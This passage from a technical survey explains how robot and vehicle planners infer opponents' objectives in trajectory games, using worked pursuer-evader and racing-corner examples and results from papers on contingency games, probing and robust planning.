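The example of a pursuer and evader on a line, from the comparison of solvers, illustrates the loop. The evader's cost is now $(y-2)^2 - w(x-y)^2$, and the pursuer does not know the weight $w$ that the evader places on distance. Solving the game gives the evader's position as $y = 4/(2-w)$. If the pursuer guesses $w = 0.5$, it predicts $y = 2.67$, but it observes the evader at 3. Near this guess, the predicted position rises at a rate of 1.78 per unit of $w$, so the pursuer should increase its guess. Gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, moves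 the guess from 0.5 to 0.62, 0.66 and then 0.67, approaching the exact value of $2/3$.

A real planner has no such formula, and its solver may take many iterations to find the trajectories. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, avoid tracing the effect of a guess through all those iterations. They use the fact that the agents' optimality conditions hold at the solution. If $z$ contains the trajectories and multipliers and $\theta$ the guessed numbers, the conditions that hold with equality form a system $F(z,\theta) = 0$. When $\theta$ changes slightly, $z$ has to change in a way that keeps $F$ at zero, so

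$$\frac{dz}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

This requires solving only one linear system after solving the game. The formula fails when a constraint is about to switch on or off, but this did not happen in 100 simulations of their basic example.

In that example, one robot follows another without knowing where it is heading, and both try to avoid coming too close. The follower estimates the destination from the other robot's last ten observed positions, which cover one second. In 100 simulated runs, this planner had 2 collisions, while one that assumed the other robot would keep a constant velocity had 13. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora then used it on a wheeled ground robot that followed a second robot and later a person, at up to 0.8 metres per second. Each plan took 0.035 seconds on average, and the robot inferred the destination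 while avoiding collisions. They reported no success rate for these demonstrations.

A harder simulation had one car merging onto a road with six others, whose preferred lanes and speeds it did not know. Each planner made 100 runs:

| How the planner modelled the other cars | Collisions | Average prediction error | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with inferred aims | 1 | 1.89 m | 0.68 s |
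| Game with aims inferred from a model without hard limits | 7 | 2.01 m | 0.63 s |
| Game with aims fixed at each car's first lane and speed | 8 | 8.18 m | 0.03 s |
| Constant velocity | 43 | 3.07 m | 0.03 s |

The game with fixed aims predicted the other cars much less accurately than the constant-velocity planner but had far fewer collisions. Expecting the other cars to react evidently prevented more crashes than predicting their positions accurately did. Inferring their aims then removed most of the remaining collisions, but planning took nearly seven times the 0.1-second control interval. The method ran in real time only with up to three cars. A neural network that supplied the first guess cut computing time by more than 60%, with a small loss in performance.

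### One best guess, a filter or a full distribution

Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora's method returns the maximum-likelihood estimate, the guess that makes the observations most likely. In the corner example, this would be "defending" after the first observation, because its likelihood is 0.80, compared with 0.41 for holding the line. The planner would then not account for the one-in-three chance that the car is holding its line. The estimate also ignores the prior, and when two answers fit equally well, the result can depend on the solver's starting point.

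A filter instead keeps a belief and updates it with each new observation. A particle filter holds many guesses at once, predicts the opponent's motion for each, and reweights them by Bayes' rule, as in the corner example. It can represent two separate possibilities, but it has to solve a game for every guess. An unscented Kalman filter needs less computation because it describes the belief with an average and a spread, and solves the game for only a few well-chosen guesses. But such a belief has only one peak, as *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the corner example, the peak might fall on a move of 0.3 metres, which neither kind of driver intends.

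Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, use a method similar to a particle filter to infer which equilibrium the other agents are following. A robot and two people cross the same space, and the robot knows everyone's objectives but not which side each person will choose when passing. The planner starts its solver from many different strategies, which lead to different equilibria. It compares the movements each equilibrium predicts with the people's observed movements, and adopts the most likely equilibrium. In simulation, this improved the robot's predictions and helped everyone do better on their objectives. The method assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium and that the robot should follow it. A race car that always did this would give up the faster line to any opponent that appeared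 to have claimed it.

Jain and colleagues do most of the computation before the journey, by training a pair of neural networks on recorded interactions that aren't labeled with any agent's intent. The first network turns an opponent's recent motion into a bell-shaped distribution over a set of hidden numbers. The second turns each sample from that distribution into a possible destination. During training, a game solver calculates how an opponent with that destination would move. The networks are then adjusted to make the calculated motion match the recording, while keeping the distribution of hidden numbers close to a standard bell curve. The second network can map samples from a single bell curve to two separate groups of destinations, so the final belief about the opponent's destination can have two peaks.

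Training on 560 simulated interactions took about 14 hours on a 32-core desktop computer. After training, the car can infer intent without the game solver, and drawing 1,000 possible destinations takes about 7 milliseconds.

Jain and colleagues tested the method at a simulated intersection where an oncoming car either turned left across the ego car's path or went straight on, with equal probability. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did with a planner that knew the other car's true destination. The table shows the hardest of the 1,500 runs, in which the other car turned left and reached the intersection first.

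| What the planner used | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Full learned distribution | 0.0% |
| Most probable destination from that distribution | 0.78% |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate from a random start | 17.05% |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate starting from the learned prior | 16.28% |
| Destination drawn from the prior, ignoring the car's motion | 17.83% |

The maximum-likelihood estimates were hardly better than ignoring the other car's motion. Before the intersection, the car would move almost the same way toward either destination, so the estimate was close to arbitrary. By the time the turn became obvious, the ego car had often committed to crossing. Most of the improvement came from the learned inference, since even its single best guess nearly eliminated collisions. The rates are consistent with a group of 129 runs, in which one collision would be 0.78%, so this test cannot establish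 how much the full distribution adds. The test also favors the learned method, which was trained on the same intersection with the same mix of destinations.

A version of the method adds a camera image of the other vehicle. In the first test, every car that turned left was blue and every car that went straight was red, so colour worked like a turn signal. In the second, colours were random, but one vehicle in five was a truck, and trucks could not turn left because of a height limit. The image then acts much like a better prior, because the chance of a left turn is 40% across all vehicles but 50% for a car and zero for a truck.

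With the image, the collision rate with left-turning cars fell from 1.57% to zero in the hardest case of the first test, and from 1.73% to 0.58% in the second. Each difference is probably just two fewer runs with a collision. A clearer benefit was smoother driving, because the ego car no longer steered away from trucks that had to go straight. Relying on trucks to go straight would be dangerous if a driver missed the height limit and turned, since the training data contained no such case.

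### Estimating cost weights during a chase

Inferring several weights at once is harder than choosing between two destinations. In *Aerial GRIPPER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a drone with a four-fingered gripper that has to catch a target trying to escape. The target's destination is known, but the planner has to infer how much weight the target gives to reaching it, staying away from the drone, limiting its speed and avoiding hard acceleration. It infers these four weights with the same kind of loop, and uses them to predict the target's movements and plan the capture.

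Chen and colleagues save time when differentiating the equilibrium by solving a linear system in small steps instead of inverting its large matrix. The steps use only products of the matrix with a vector. In simulation, one update took 20 milliseconds on average, compared with 29 for a solver that inverted the matrix and 79 for one that estimated the weights and trajectories together.

Their formula for the slope also treats the drone's own plan as fixed, although changing the target's weights would alter both plans. For the pursuer and evader on a line, this shortcut gives a slope of 2.67 instead of the true 1.78. The slope still has the right sign, so the guess improves if the steps are small enough.

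The simulated target moved at an average of 0.37 metres per second and a maximum of 1.21. The planner caught it in every run, as did the slower solver that inverted the matrix. Predicting a constant velocity reduced the success rate to 58%. A controller that steered towards the target's current position and matched its speed never caught it. The drone also failed to catch the target with a horizon of 10 steps but succeeded with 20, even though the prediction error rose from 1.4 to 8 millimetres.

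In the physical tests, the target was a wheeled ground robot with a top speed of 0.25 metres per second. The drone caught it in all five attempts, and the estimated weights settled within 4 seconds. The ground robot did not follow its own plan exactly, so the inference can work despite some departure from an equilibrium. The conditions were otherwise favourable. A motion-capture system measured positions to within a millimetre, a computer on the ground did the planning, and the target's planner used the type of cost function that the drone assumed. Chen and colleagues also had to retune the inference settings after the simulations.

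A network can learn to estimate the weights beforehand. In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) train one that takes a second of motion and a map of the surroundings as input. It estimates each agent's weights on reaching its goal, keeping its distance from others, staying in its lane and limiting its control effort.

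To train the network, they take 500 demonstrated trajectories and generate 30 alternatives to each from the same starting state. They assume that the probability of a trajectory falls exponentially with its weighted cost, and adjust the network to make the demonstrations more probable than the alternatives. Training this inverse game does not require solving a new game at every step. The forward game then uses the estimated weights to plan, with a penalty for departing from a reference way of driving that is larger when another agent or an obstacle is near.

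In 50 simulated runs of a five-car merge, the full system had no collisions. An earlier method with a simpler network and a fixed penalty had 2, an open-loop game solver had 3, and a constant-velocity planner had 6. Removing the new network led to 2 collisions, and fixing the penalty led to 1. With two agents exchanging positions, the system had no clear advantage over simpler ones. With twenty, it had 4 collisions, against 7 for the earlier method and 15 for the open-loop solver. The system seems to help when many agents interact, although the collision counts for the merge are small.

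The weight errors that Liu, Niu and colleagues report are hard to interpret. They define the error as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. This cannot exceed 1 when all the weights are positive, but they report errors as high as 6.51. They also ran the planner on two small robots sharing a space with a person. Planning took 35 milliseconds on average, fast enough for the task, but they give no success rate. All these tasks were cooperative in that everyone wanted to get past everyone else safely.

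### When different aims produce the same motion

Different objectives can lead to the same movements. Suppose the pursuer on the line also doesn't know the evader's preferred position, $g$, which was 2 before. The equilibrium position becomes

$$y = \frac{2g}{2-w}.$$

An evader at position 3 might prefer position 2 but be fleeing the pursuer, with a weight of two-thirds on distance from it. Or it might prefer position 3 and not care about the pursuer. One observation is not enough to tell which, but if the pursuer moved to 1 and stayed there, the fleeing evader would go to 4 and the other would remain at 3.

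Even unlimited data on an agent's motion cannot determine the overall size of its weights, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves its best choice unchanged. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so Chen and colleagues, like Liu, Niu and colleagues, compare weight vectors by the angle between them.

A single large weight can dominate this angle-based measure. In the drone's physical tests, the target's true weights appear to have been 100, 10, 10 and 1, and the first guess 120, 20, 5 and 0.5. The guess for evasion was twice the true value, but the angle-based error was only about 0.004. A small error by this measure therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate of how strongly the target favors evasion.

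Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate weights either. In the drone simulations, the solver that estimated weights and trajectories together had an average prediction error of 2.9 millimetres, compared with 8.1 for Chen and colleagues' method, but its error in the weights was 28 times larger. Chen and colleagues explain that different weights can produce similar equilibrium trajectories over a short horizon. The wrong weights may do no harm if the capture happens within that horizon, but they become a problem when the planner uses them to predict a reaction to something it has not yet tried, such as an attack on the other side.

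Sometimes an opponent's movements give no information about its intent. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars on a single-lane road, where the rear car preferred to travel at about either 30% or 70% of the maximum speed. When the front car was slower than that preferred speed, the rear car had to follow it, so its motion no longer depended on its preference. The learned belief about the preferred speed then stayed broad, with two peaks, close to the prior. When the front car was fast enough not to hold up the rear car, the belief narrowed to the correct speed. Similarly, the cornering speed of a race car stuck behind a good block gives little indication of how much faster it could go.

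### When the aims change or the model leaves something out

An estimate can also go out of date. Most of these methods assume that the opponent's weights stay constant while the planner estimates them, but a driver may defend for half a lap and then decide to save the tyres. Chen and colleagues expect their method to handle slow changes, but acknowledge that sudden changes of strategy could cause problems.

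The corner example shows how old evidence can delay recognising a change of intent. After twelve independent observations of 0.4 metres, the chasing car would be 99.97% sure that its opponent defends. If the opponent then switched to holding its line exactly, four observations of 0 metres would bring the belief back only to 50%. The chasing car could use just the latest few observations, as Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora do with their one-second window, but each estimate would be noisier. It could also include the chance of a switch in its update. If the opponent has a 10% chance of switching between observations, a belief of 0.88 falls to 0.80 before the next observation, which keeps the belief from becoming so strong that the planner misses a change. Peters and colleagues include this kind of step because people may move to a different equilibrium as the robot acts.

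A cost function with a missing term causes errors that more data will not remove. If the evader prefers position 3, but the pursuer's model fixes the preferred position at 2, the pursuer will wrongly infer from the inverse game that the evader is fleeing. The model will still fit the evader's movements perfectly for as long as the pursuer keeps playing the same way.

In the seven-car merge, one solver inferred the other cars' aims from a model without hard limits, such as lane boundaries, speed limits and a traffic light. In such a model, a car that has to slow down can look like one that prefers to go slowly. This solver's error in the estimated aims was about four times that of the full method. The larger error probably explains its extra collisions, since both planners respected all the limits when choosing their own trajectories.

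Most of these experiments do not test the larger risk, that the model of the opponent is wrong, because a program generated the opponent's behaviour from the same family of cost functions that the estimator used. A human racing driver may care about things that those functions leave out, such as tyre wear, championship points or a grudge. The demonstrations with people are the main exceptions, but without success rates they do not show how well the inferred weights describe a person.

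### When the opponent is inferring too

Inverse-game solvers also calculate the equilibrium as if the opponent already knew the ego agent's weights. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the target knows the drone's full objective. In most contests, however, each side is still trying to work out what the other wants.

The pursuer and evader show how this can bias an estimate. The evader's true weight on distance is 0.5, but it wrongly believes that moving costs the pursuer three times as much as it does. It therefore expects the pursuer to stay nearer to 0, and chooses $y = 3.2$ instead of 2.67. The pursuer assumes that the evader knows its real costs, so it infers a weight of 0.75, which would explain this position exactly, and mistakes the evader's false belief for a stronger wish to escape. If the pursuer took that belief into account, it would recover the correct weight.

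Soltanian and Zhang turn this correction into an algorithm. Each agent estimates the other's intent, and also what the other currently believes about the agent's own intent. At every time step, it uses these estimates to predict both agents' actions, observes what happens, and updates the estimates. It chooses its action using its true intent, but interprets the other's action using its estimate of what the other believes. They prove that the estimates converge for a class of games in which each agent's action depends linearly on its own intent, provided that the learning steps are small and the motion is informative enough. If each agent treats the other as fully informed, the estimates may fail to converge however small the steps are.

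They tested the algorithm in 300 simulated runs with two cars crossing an intersection. Each car had a random level of aggressiveness that the other did not know. There were 13 collisions when each car treated the other as fully informed, 4 when each modelled the other as a learner, and none when the cars knew each other's aggressiveness from the start. Planning for the most dangerous level of aggressiveness at every step led to 2 collisions, but crossings took longer on average.

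Soltanian and Zhang also added a penalty for being misunderstood, which made each car move in ways that helped the other learn its intent. With enough weight on this penalty, there were no collisions and the average crossing time fell from 1.60 to 1.50 seconds, but the cars accelerated and braked about 12% harder. Such signals benefit both drivers on a road, but a racing driver may prefer that its opponent misread its intent.

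The algorithm requires the other agent's learning rule and initial belief as inputs. In a lane-merging simulation, it still identified the correct intent in all 50 runs when the value assumed for the other car's initial belief was wrong by up to 70%. With larger errors, the estimates began to diverge. Soltanian and Zhang suggest that an agent could learn the other's learning rule from data, as other researchers have tried to do for people. A race offers little data for this, because two cars may compete for position at only a few corners.

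## Acting while the intent is still uncertain

One sideways move by the leading car left the chasing car 66% sure that it would defend the inside of the corner. The chasing car must now decide how to act on that belief. Suppose, for illustration, that its two ways past have the following costs, which combine lost time with the risk of contact:

| | Leading car defends the inside | Leading car holds its line |
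|---|---|---|
| **Pass on the inside** | 10 | 1 |
| **Pass on the outside** | 2 | 4 |

The simplest planner bets on the likeliest intent. It assumes that the leading car will defend, and passes on the outside. A planner that minimises expected cost weighs both possibilities:

$$\text{inside: } 0.66\times 10 + 0.34\times 1 = 6.94, \qquad \text{outside: } 0.66\times 2 + 0.34\times 4 = 2.68.$$

It also passes on the outside, but the two planners disagree at some lower beliefs. At a belief of 0.33, the first planner would assume that the leading car will hold its line and would pass on the inside, with an expected cost of 3.97, compared with 3.34 on the outside. Passing on the inside makes sense only if the chance of a defence is below about 27%, because a wrong guess there has such a high cost.

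A more cautious planner chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost. Suppose the chasing car could also stay behind until the next straight, at a cost of 3 whatever the leading car does. The worst-case planner would stay behind, since passing on the outside might cost 4. The expected-cost planner would still pass, because the expected cost of passing is only 2.68.

### What waiting is worth

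If the chasing car could wait until the intent was clear, it would always pick the better side. It would pay 2 if the leading car defends and 1 if it does not, so the expected cost would be

$$0.66\times 2 + 0.34\times 1 = 1.66,$$

plus whatever the delay costs in speed and room. Waiting therefore beats passing on the outside at once if the delay costs less than 1.02.

All of that benefit comes from the 34% chance that the leading car holds its line, in which case switching to the inside would lower the chasing car's cost by 3. After three observations, when the belief has risen to 88%, waiting is worth only 0.36. Waiting is worth most, about 2.18, at a belief of 27%, where the two sides have the same expected cost. At 50%, where the chasing car is least certain of the intent, it is worth 1.50.

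These figures hold only if waiting removes all doubt. If the chasing car would still misread the intent one time in ten, the expected cost after waiting rises from 1.66 to 2.29, and waiting is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than 0.39. The chasing car may also learn nothing by waiting, because a defender can hold its line until the attack begins.

The chasing car can do better than simply waiting for the opponent's intent to become clear. It can keep moving along a line that leaves both passes open, so that it loses less from the delay, or it can provoke a reaction that reveals the intent sooner.

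### A shared start with several continuations

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) turns the first of these ideas into a game. In its example, a driver approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the road but might turn back. The driver slows down and steers to pass behind the pedestrian, ready to brake and go round the other side if the pedestrian turns back.

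The planner computes a separate trajectory for each possible intent $\theta$, but forces all of them to begin the same way:

$$\min_{\{u_\theta\}} \; \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, J(u_\theta, v_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\theta,t} = u_{\theta',t} \;\text{ for all } t < t_b.$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the robot's belief in intent $\theta$, $u_\theta$ is the robot's sequence of inputs for that intent, and $v_\theta$ is the other agent's sequence if it has that intent. The branching time $t_b$ is when the robot expects to know the intent. Until then it must use the same inputs for every intent, because it cannot yet tell them apart. Each possible version of the other agent minimises its own cost in response to the robot's trajectory for that version, and the solver looks for an equilibrium among all of them.

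Every branch must also meet the collision limits for its own intent. An intent with a probability of 5% has little effect on the expected cost, but its collision limits apply in full. The shared start must therefore allow a safe continuation for every intent on the planner's list, however unlikely.

Two familiar planners are special cases of this game. The trajectories share nothing when the branching time is as early as possible, so the robot must immediately pick one, usually the one for the most likely intent. If the branching time is at the end of the horizon, the robot has a single trajectory that must work for every intent. This second planner brakes hard near the pedestrian because it treats both sides of the road as blocked.

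### Estimating when the intent will become clear

Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time from the previous plan, which contains a predicted movement for each intent. The planner treats each prediction as if it were real observations and updates its belief step by step. For each intent, it records when the remaining uncertainty would fall below a threshold, then uses the latest of these times as the branching time. With two possible intents, the threshold corresponds to being about 96% sure.

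At the corner, a defender would move 0.6 metres sideways and a car holding its line would not move sideways at all. Starting from a belief of 0.66, the chasing car would need two more observations to reach the threshold if the leading car moved exactly as predicted for either intent. If it kept seeing moves of 0.4 metres, it would need four. An estimate that assumes exact moves can therefore be too early when the opponent's movements fall between the predictions.

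Peters and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of the pedestrian scenario and of a car overtaking another car that might change lanes. They ran each scenario from 70 starting positions and varied the planner's assumption about how closely people would follow its predictions. The robot planned 5 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.2 seconds. Planners that considered only the most likely intent, or assumed constant velocity, failed significantly more often than the others, which each failed in less than 1% of runs.

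The branching time mainly affected efficiency. Assuming that the intent would never become clear made the robot brake unnecessarily. Assuming that it would become clear one step later was also less efficient than using the estimated branching time, although failures stayed below 1%, probably because the robot could correct its plan at every step. A planner given the true branching time, which it could not know in practice, did better than one using the estimate. An error in either direction therefore wastes time or control effort, and a planner that updates less often might also lose safety margin if it expects the intent to become clear earlier than it does.

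The simulated people acted on a fixed intent and did not try to hide it. The game also treats the branching time as fixed, so neither agent's planned actions can change it. The planner therefore assigns no value to provoking an early reaction and does not account for an opponent who might delay one. Both omissions matter more in a race than at a pedestrian crossing.

With five opponents and three possible intents each, a full set of branches would cover 243 combinations. Using one branching time for all of them implies that every opponent's intent becomes clear at the same moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) removes this assumption by allowing several branching times. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes other ways to set the branching time while driving, using the information the car expects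 to gain or the positions other vehicles could reach. According to the review, games with branches remain hard to solve quickly in dense traffic.

### Planning faster with several possible intents

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, reduce the computing time by turning the problem into a potential game, in which one optimisation gives an equilibrium. They treat every possible version of an agent as a separate player. An opponent that might be fast or slow becomes two players, and each player minimises its expected cost against the versions of the others that it might meet. The potential is

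$$P = \sum_a p(a)\,c_a + \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,c_{ab},$$

where $c_a$ is version $a$'s own driving cost and $c_{ab}$ is the penalty when versions $a$ and $b$ of two different agents come too close. The second sum counts each pair once, and the weights are the probabilities of each version and each pair. Versions of the same agent never interact, so the solver can divide the work among processors.

They show that a contingency game has the same structure, with the shared start as an extra constraint. Their program replaces that constraint with a heavy penalty on differences between the branches before the branching time. For one car overtaking another, it took 0.006 seconds with two possible intents and 0.059 seconds with ten. The original contingency solver took 0.275 seconds with two and 22.8 seconds with ten. The new solver was faster partly because it ran many processes at once on a two-processor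 server, but its computing time also grew much more slowly as they added intents.

Huang and colleagues then compared planning for the most likely intent with minimising expected cost, without branches. They ran 500 simulations of an intersection and 500 of a merge for each planner. Two planners kept their initial belief throughout, and two updated it from the other cars' movements. The table gives the average closest distance to another car and the ego car's average acceleration. Lower acceleration means smoother driving.

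| Planner | Intersection: distance | Intersection: acceleration | Merge: distance | Merge: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest intent, fixed belief | 2.39 m | 0.99 m/s² | 2.12 m | 0.34 m/s² |
| Expected cost, fixed belief | 2.83 m | 0.87 m/s² | 2.35 m | 0.29 m/s² |
| Likeliest intent, updated belief | 2.87 m | 0.84 m/s² | 2.20 m | 0.33 m/s² |
| Expected cost, updated belief | 2.95 m | 0.82 m/s² | 2.32 m | 0.28 m/s² |

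Weighing all the intents clearly helped when the belief stayed fixed. At the intersection, however, updating the belief helped the likeliest-intent planner just as much, and weighing the intents then added only 8 centimetres. Planning for a single intent does less harm when the planner can soon correct a wrong guess, but it remains dangerous when the planner must choose immediately. In one run, the likeliest-intent planner estimated a 51% chance that each of two other cars would slow down, tried to cross in front of both, and collided. The expected-cost planner crossed safely from the same start.

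The planner was also tested on small wheeled robots moving at about 0.15 metres per second. It took roughly 0.05 seconds to compute each plan, and the ego robot got through both a merge and an intersection with every combination of fast and slow opponents. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and each opponent had only two possible speeds.

This speed depends on assumptions that suit traffic better than racing. All agents must agree on the probabilities of each other's intents, and two cars that come too close must incur the same penalty. The penalty is not shared equally when a leading car gains by blocking the car behind it. The planner also penalizes collisions rather than ruling them out with a hard constraint.

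### Provoking a revealing reaction

A probe is an action that an agent takes partly to see how the opponent responds. At the corner, the chasing car might make an early move towards the inside. Suppose this causes a defender to move 1.2 metres across instead of 0.6, while a car holding its line still does not move. With the same measurement error of 0.3 metres, seeing a defender move exactly as predicted would multiply the odds of a defence by

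$$e^{1.2^2/(2\times 0.3^2)} = e^{8} \approx 3000,$$

compared with $e^2 \approx 7.4$ without the probe. Doubling the difference between the two reactions makes one observation as informative as four independent ones. The probe is worthwhile if this saves more than the early move costs.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, build a planner that looks for such situations. They call a state a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things next. The planner scores a state $s$ by the total disagreement between the goals,

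$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\bigl(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal $i$, and $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The robot searches several moves ahead, alternating its own moves with the person's likely replies. It prefers sequences that advance its task and lead to states with high disagreement, takes the first step, and then observes the person and plans again.

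In the collaborative test, a robot helped a person prepare one of 30 meals without knowing which. They took turns, and many recipes shared their first steps. The robot did jobs that suited many meals, such as fetching a spoon or water, and left the person to do the steps that distinguished the recipes. In simulation, the robot usually first guessed the meal correctly within the first third of the task. Recipes needed 18.7 steps on average, and the pair took 0.7 extra. With a planner that chose actions for the largest immediate change in its belief, the pair took 7.0 extra steps, and with one that mainly helped with the most likely recipe, they took 11.0. The planner that aimed to change its belief often committed to a recipe too early, which made it less useful.

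The competitive test was hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots. The hider followed one of six to eight possible routes, and the seeker knew the possible routes but not which one the hider had chosen. Whenever the hider saw the seeker, it made a fixed evasive move and then resumed its route. The seeker learned to show itself, drive the hider towards a place where the routes separated, and move out of sight. It could then watch which way the hider went and intercept it.

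In all four simulated maps, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random and one that chased the hider whenever it was visible. In a real laboratory, with five trials for each of six routes, it needed 27 steps on average, while the random seeker needed 39 more and the chasing seeker 24 more. The chasing seeker did badly partly because it kept coming into the hider's view, which triggered more evasion. Ghose and colleagues measured the time to capture but not the accuracy of the seeker's guesses. They also did not test a seeker that stayed out of sight without probing, so the advantage may come from stealth as well as better inference.

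The studies had no recruited participants. Programs played the people in simulation, and one of the researchers played the cook and the hider in the experiments with real robots. In the laboratory, the researcher steered the hider along an assigned route, so the result is little evidence of how someone would respond after recognising the probe. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people act rationally and never change their goal during a task. The seeker's tactic worked because the hider predictably returned to its route, but a racing driver who noticed an early feint might ignore it.

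*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) provides evidence that probing can also help when both sides plan. Its planner considers what an agent might observe later and how that could improve the agent's next decisions. In variants of a pursuit-evasion game, players did better by actively gathering information. However, the method was not designed for speed, and its players do not randomise, which could make their probes easier to anticipate.

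### Moving into position before the goal is known

An agent can also prepare for several of the opponent's possible goals without trying to learn which is the real one. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) describes police trying to stop a suspect who may leave a city by bus, train or plane. An earlier method looked for a way to block the suspect only after narrowing down the goal. By then the suspect was often too close to escaping to be stopped.

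Their method works with landmarks, conditions that must hold at some point in every plan for reaching a goal. If the suspect has to cross a certain square to reach the station, the police can prevent the escape by closing that square in time. The planner repeats these steps:

1. It uses the suspect's movements to narrow the list of possible goals.
2. It looks for a landmark that all the remaining goals share and that the police can remove in time. If it finds one, it plans to remove it.
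3. Otherwise, it lists the landmarks of each goal separately and moves the police one step towards their centroid, the reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost of getting to them. A landmark that serves two goals counts twice.

In one example, three squares lie on the way to both the bus and the train, so the centroid is near them. The police move one square towards the centroid while the suspect takes a first step that makes the plane an unlikely destination. The police can then close one of the three squares on their next move. If the police had stood still during the first step, no plan would have stopped the suspect.

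Pozanco and colleagues generated 100 problems in each of four simulated settings. The table shows how often each method stopped the opponent.

| Setting | Wait for the goal | Move at random first | Head for one possible goal first | Head for the centroid first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police chase | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Spoiling a word built from blocks | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Disrupting a planetary rover | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
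| Competing to hire graduates | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

In every setting, heading early for a possible goal or the centroid worked better than waiting, but moving at random helped only in the word-building problems. In the rover problems, the centroid had no advantage over a randomly chosen goal. The centroid can also be the wrong place to go. Suppose two equally likely exits are 16 metres apart, and a guard can cover 6 metres after learning which one the opponent will use. A guard standing halfway between them is 8 metres from each and stops nobody. A guard standing between them but 6 metres from one exit stops half the escapes, even though the average distance to the exits is still 8 metres. A leading car that stays in the middle of the track to cover both sides has the same problem if it cannot reach either side in time.

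The opponents in these tests followed an optimal plan that did not change when the other agent moved. The blocking agent saw every action and knew the full list of goals. The centroid method took about 40 to 62 seconds per update, which is too slow for a race car, though a race car could still use the idea of positioning early.

### Allowing for small departures from the expected plan

All these methods need a list of possible intents, but the opponent's actual movement may differ slightly from the one predicted for each intent. Planning for the worst possible movement would cover this, but could make the ego agent too cautious to compete. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) develop a compromise for drones and air taxis that share airspace without central control.

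Each agent plans as if an imaginary adversary could alter the other agents' controls to bring them closer. For each step $H$ of the plan, the adversary can choose a different set of alterations, but their total size has a limit:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \lVert \hat{u}_k - u_k \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Here $u_k$ is the other agent's expected input, $\hat{u}_k$ is the altered one, and $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's budget. A budget of zero gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and a larger one gives more protection. The adversary alters the controls, so it can use only movements that the other agent could make.

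In the tests, an agent's position changed at each step by 0.1 times its input. The adversary could therefore shift an agent by at most $0.1\,\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ after $H$ steps. With the budget of $\varepsilon = 2$ used in the tests, this is 0.2 units after one step and 0.89 after twenty. Two agents travelling side by side, 2 units apart, would still be more than a unit apart after the largest possible shift, so they have little reason to change course, while agents approaching head-on have much more.

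The computed trajectories fit this reasoning. The robust planner changed the head-on trajectories 2.3 times as much as the parallel ones, measured by the area between the new and original paths. Raising the penalty for being close instead pushed the agents apart by a similar amount in both cases. The robust plans took between 1.41 and 2.01 times as long to compute as the ordinary ones, including the time to find an ordinary plan as a starting point. With a general-purpose solver, they took at most 0.064 seconds for two agents and nearly 2 seconds for eight.

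Qin and colleagues assume that all agents have the same linear dynamics and the same budget, which keeps the problem a potential game. But race cars near the limit of their grip do not have linear dynamics, and an attacker and a defender may want different amounts of protection. The experiments compare paths and computing times but do not test whether the wider paths prevent collisions when another agent departs from its plan. Here too, the planner only penalizes closeness, so a car would still need a separate safeguard to enforce a minimum distance.

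## Randomising, feinting and facing disguised intent

Most of the simulated opponents so far have acted on a fixed intent without trying to hide it. A racing driver has good reason to hide their intent, because a rival who can predict an attack can block it.

In the first version of the corner, an attack on a covered side always failed. Suppose now that covering a side only makes a pass there harder, and that the chasing car passes with these probabilities:

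| | Leading car covers the inside | Leading car covers the outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on the inside** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Attack on the outside** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A chasing car that always attacks on the same side can guarantee at most a 20% chance of passing. A leading car that knows which side to expect will cover it, and the pass will then succeed 10% of the time on the inside and 20% on the outside.

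Suppose instead that the chasing car attacks on the inside with probability $p$. The pass then succeeds with probability

$$0.1p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.4p \quad\text{or}\quad 0.6p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4p,$$

depending on whether the leading car covers the inside or the outside. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at $p = 0.375$, and both are then 0.35. The leading car can know this probability exactly and still not reduce the chance of a pass, as long as it cannot tell which side is coming this time.

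The leading car has the same problem. It concedes a pass 50% of the time if it always covers the inside, 60% if it always covers the outside, and 35% if it tosses a coin to choose between them.

A planner that randomises also fails to exploit a predictable opponent. If the leading car always covered the outside, a planner that detected the habit would attack on the inside and pass 60% of the time, while the mixture would pass only 35% of the time.

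### Randomising between trajectories

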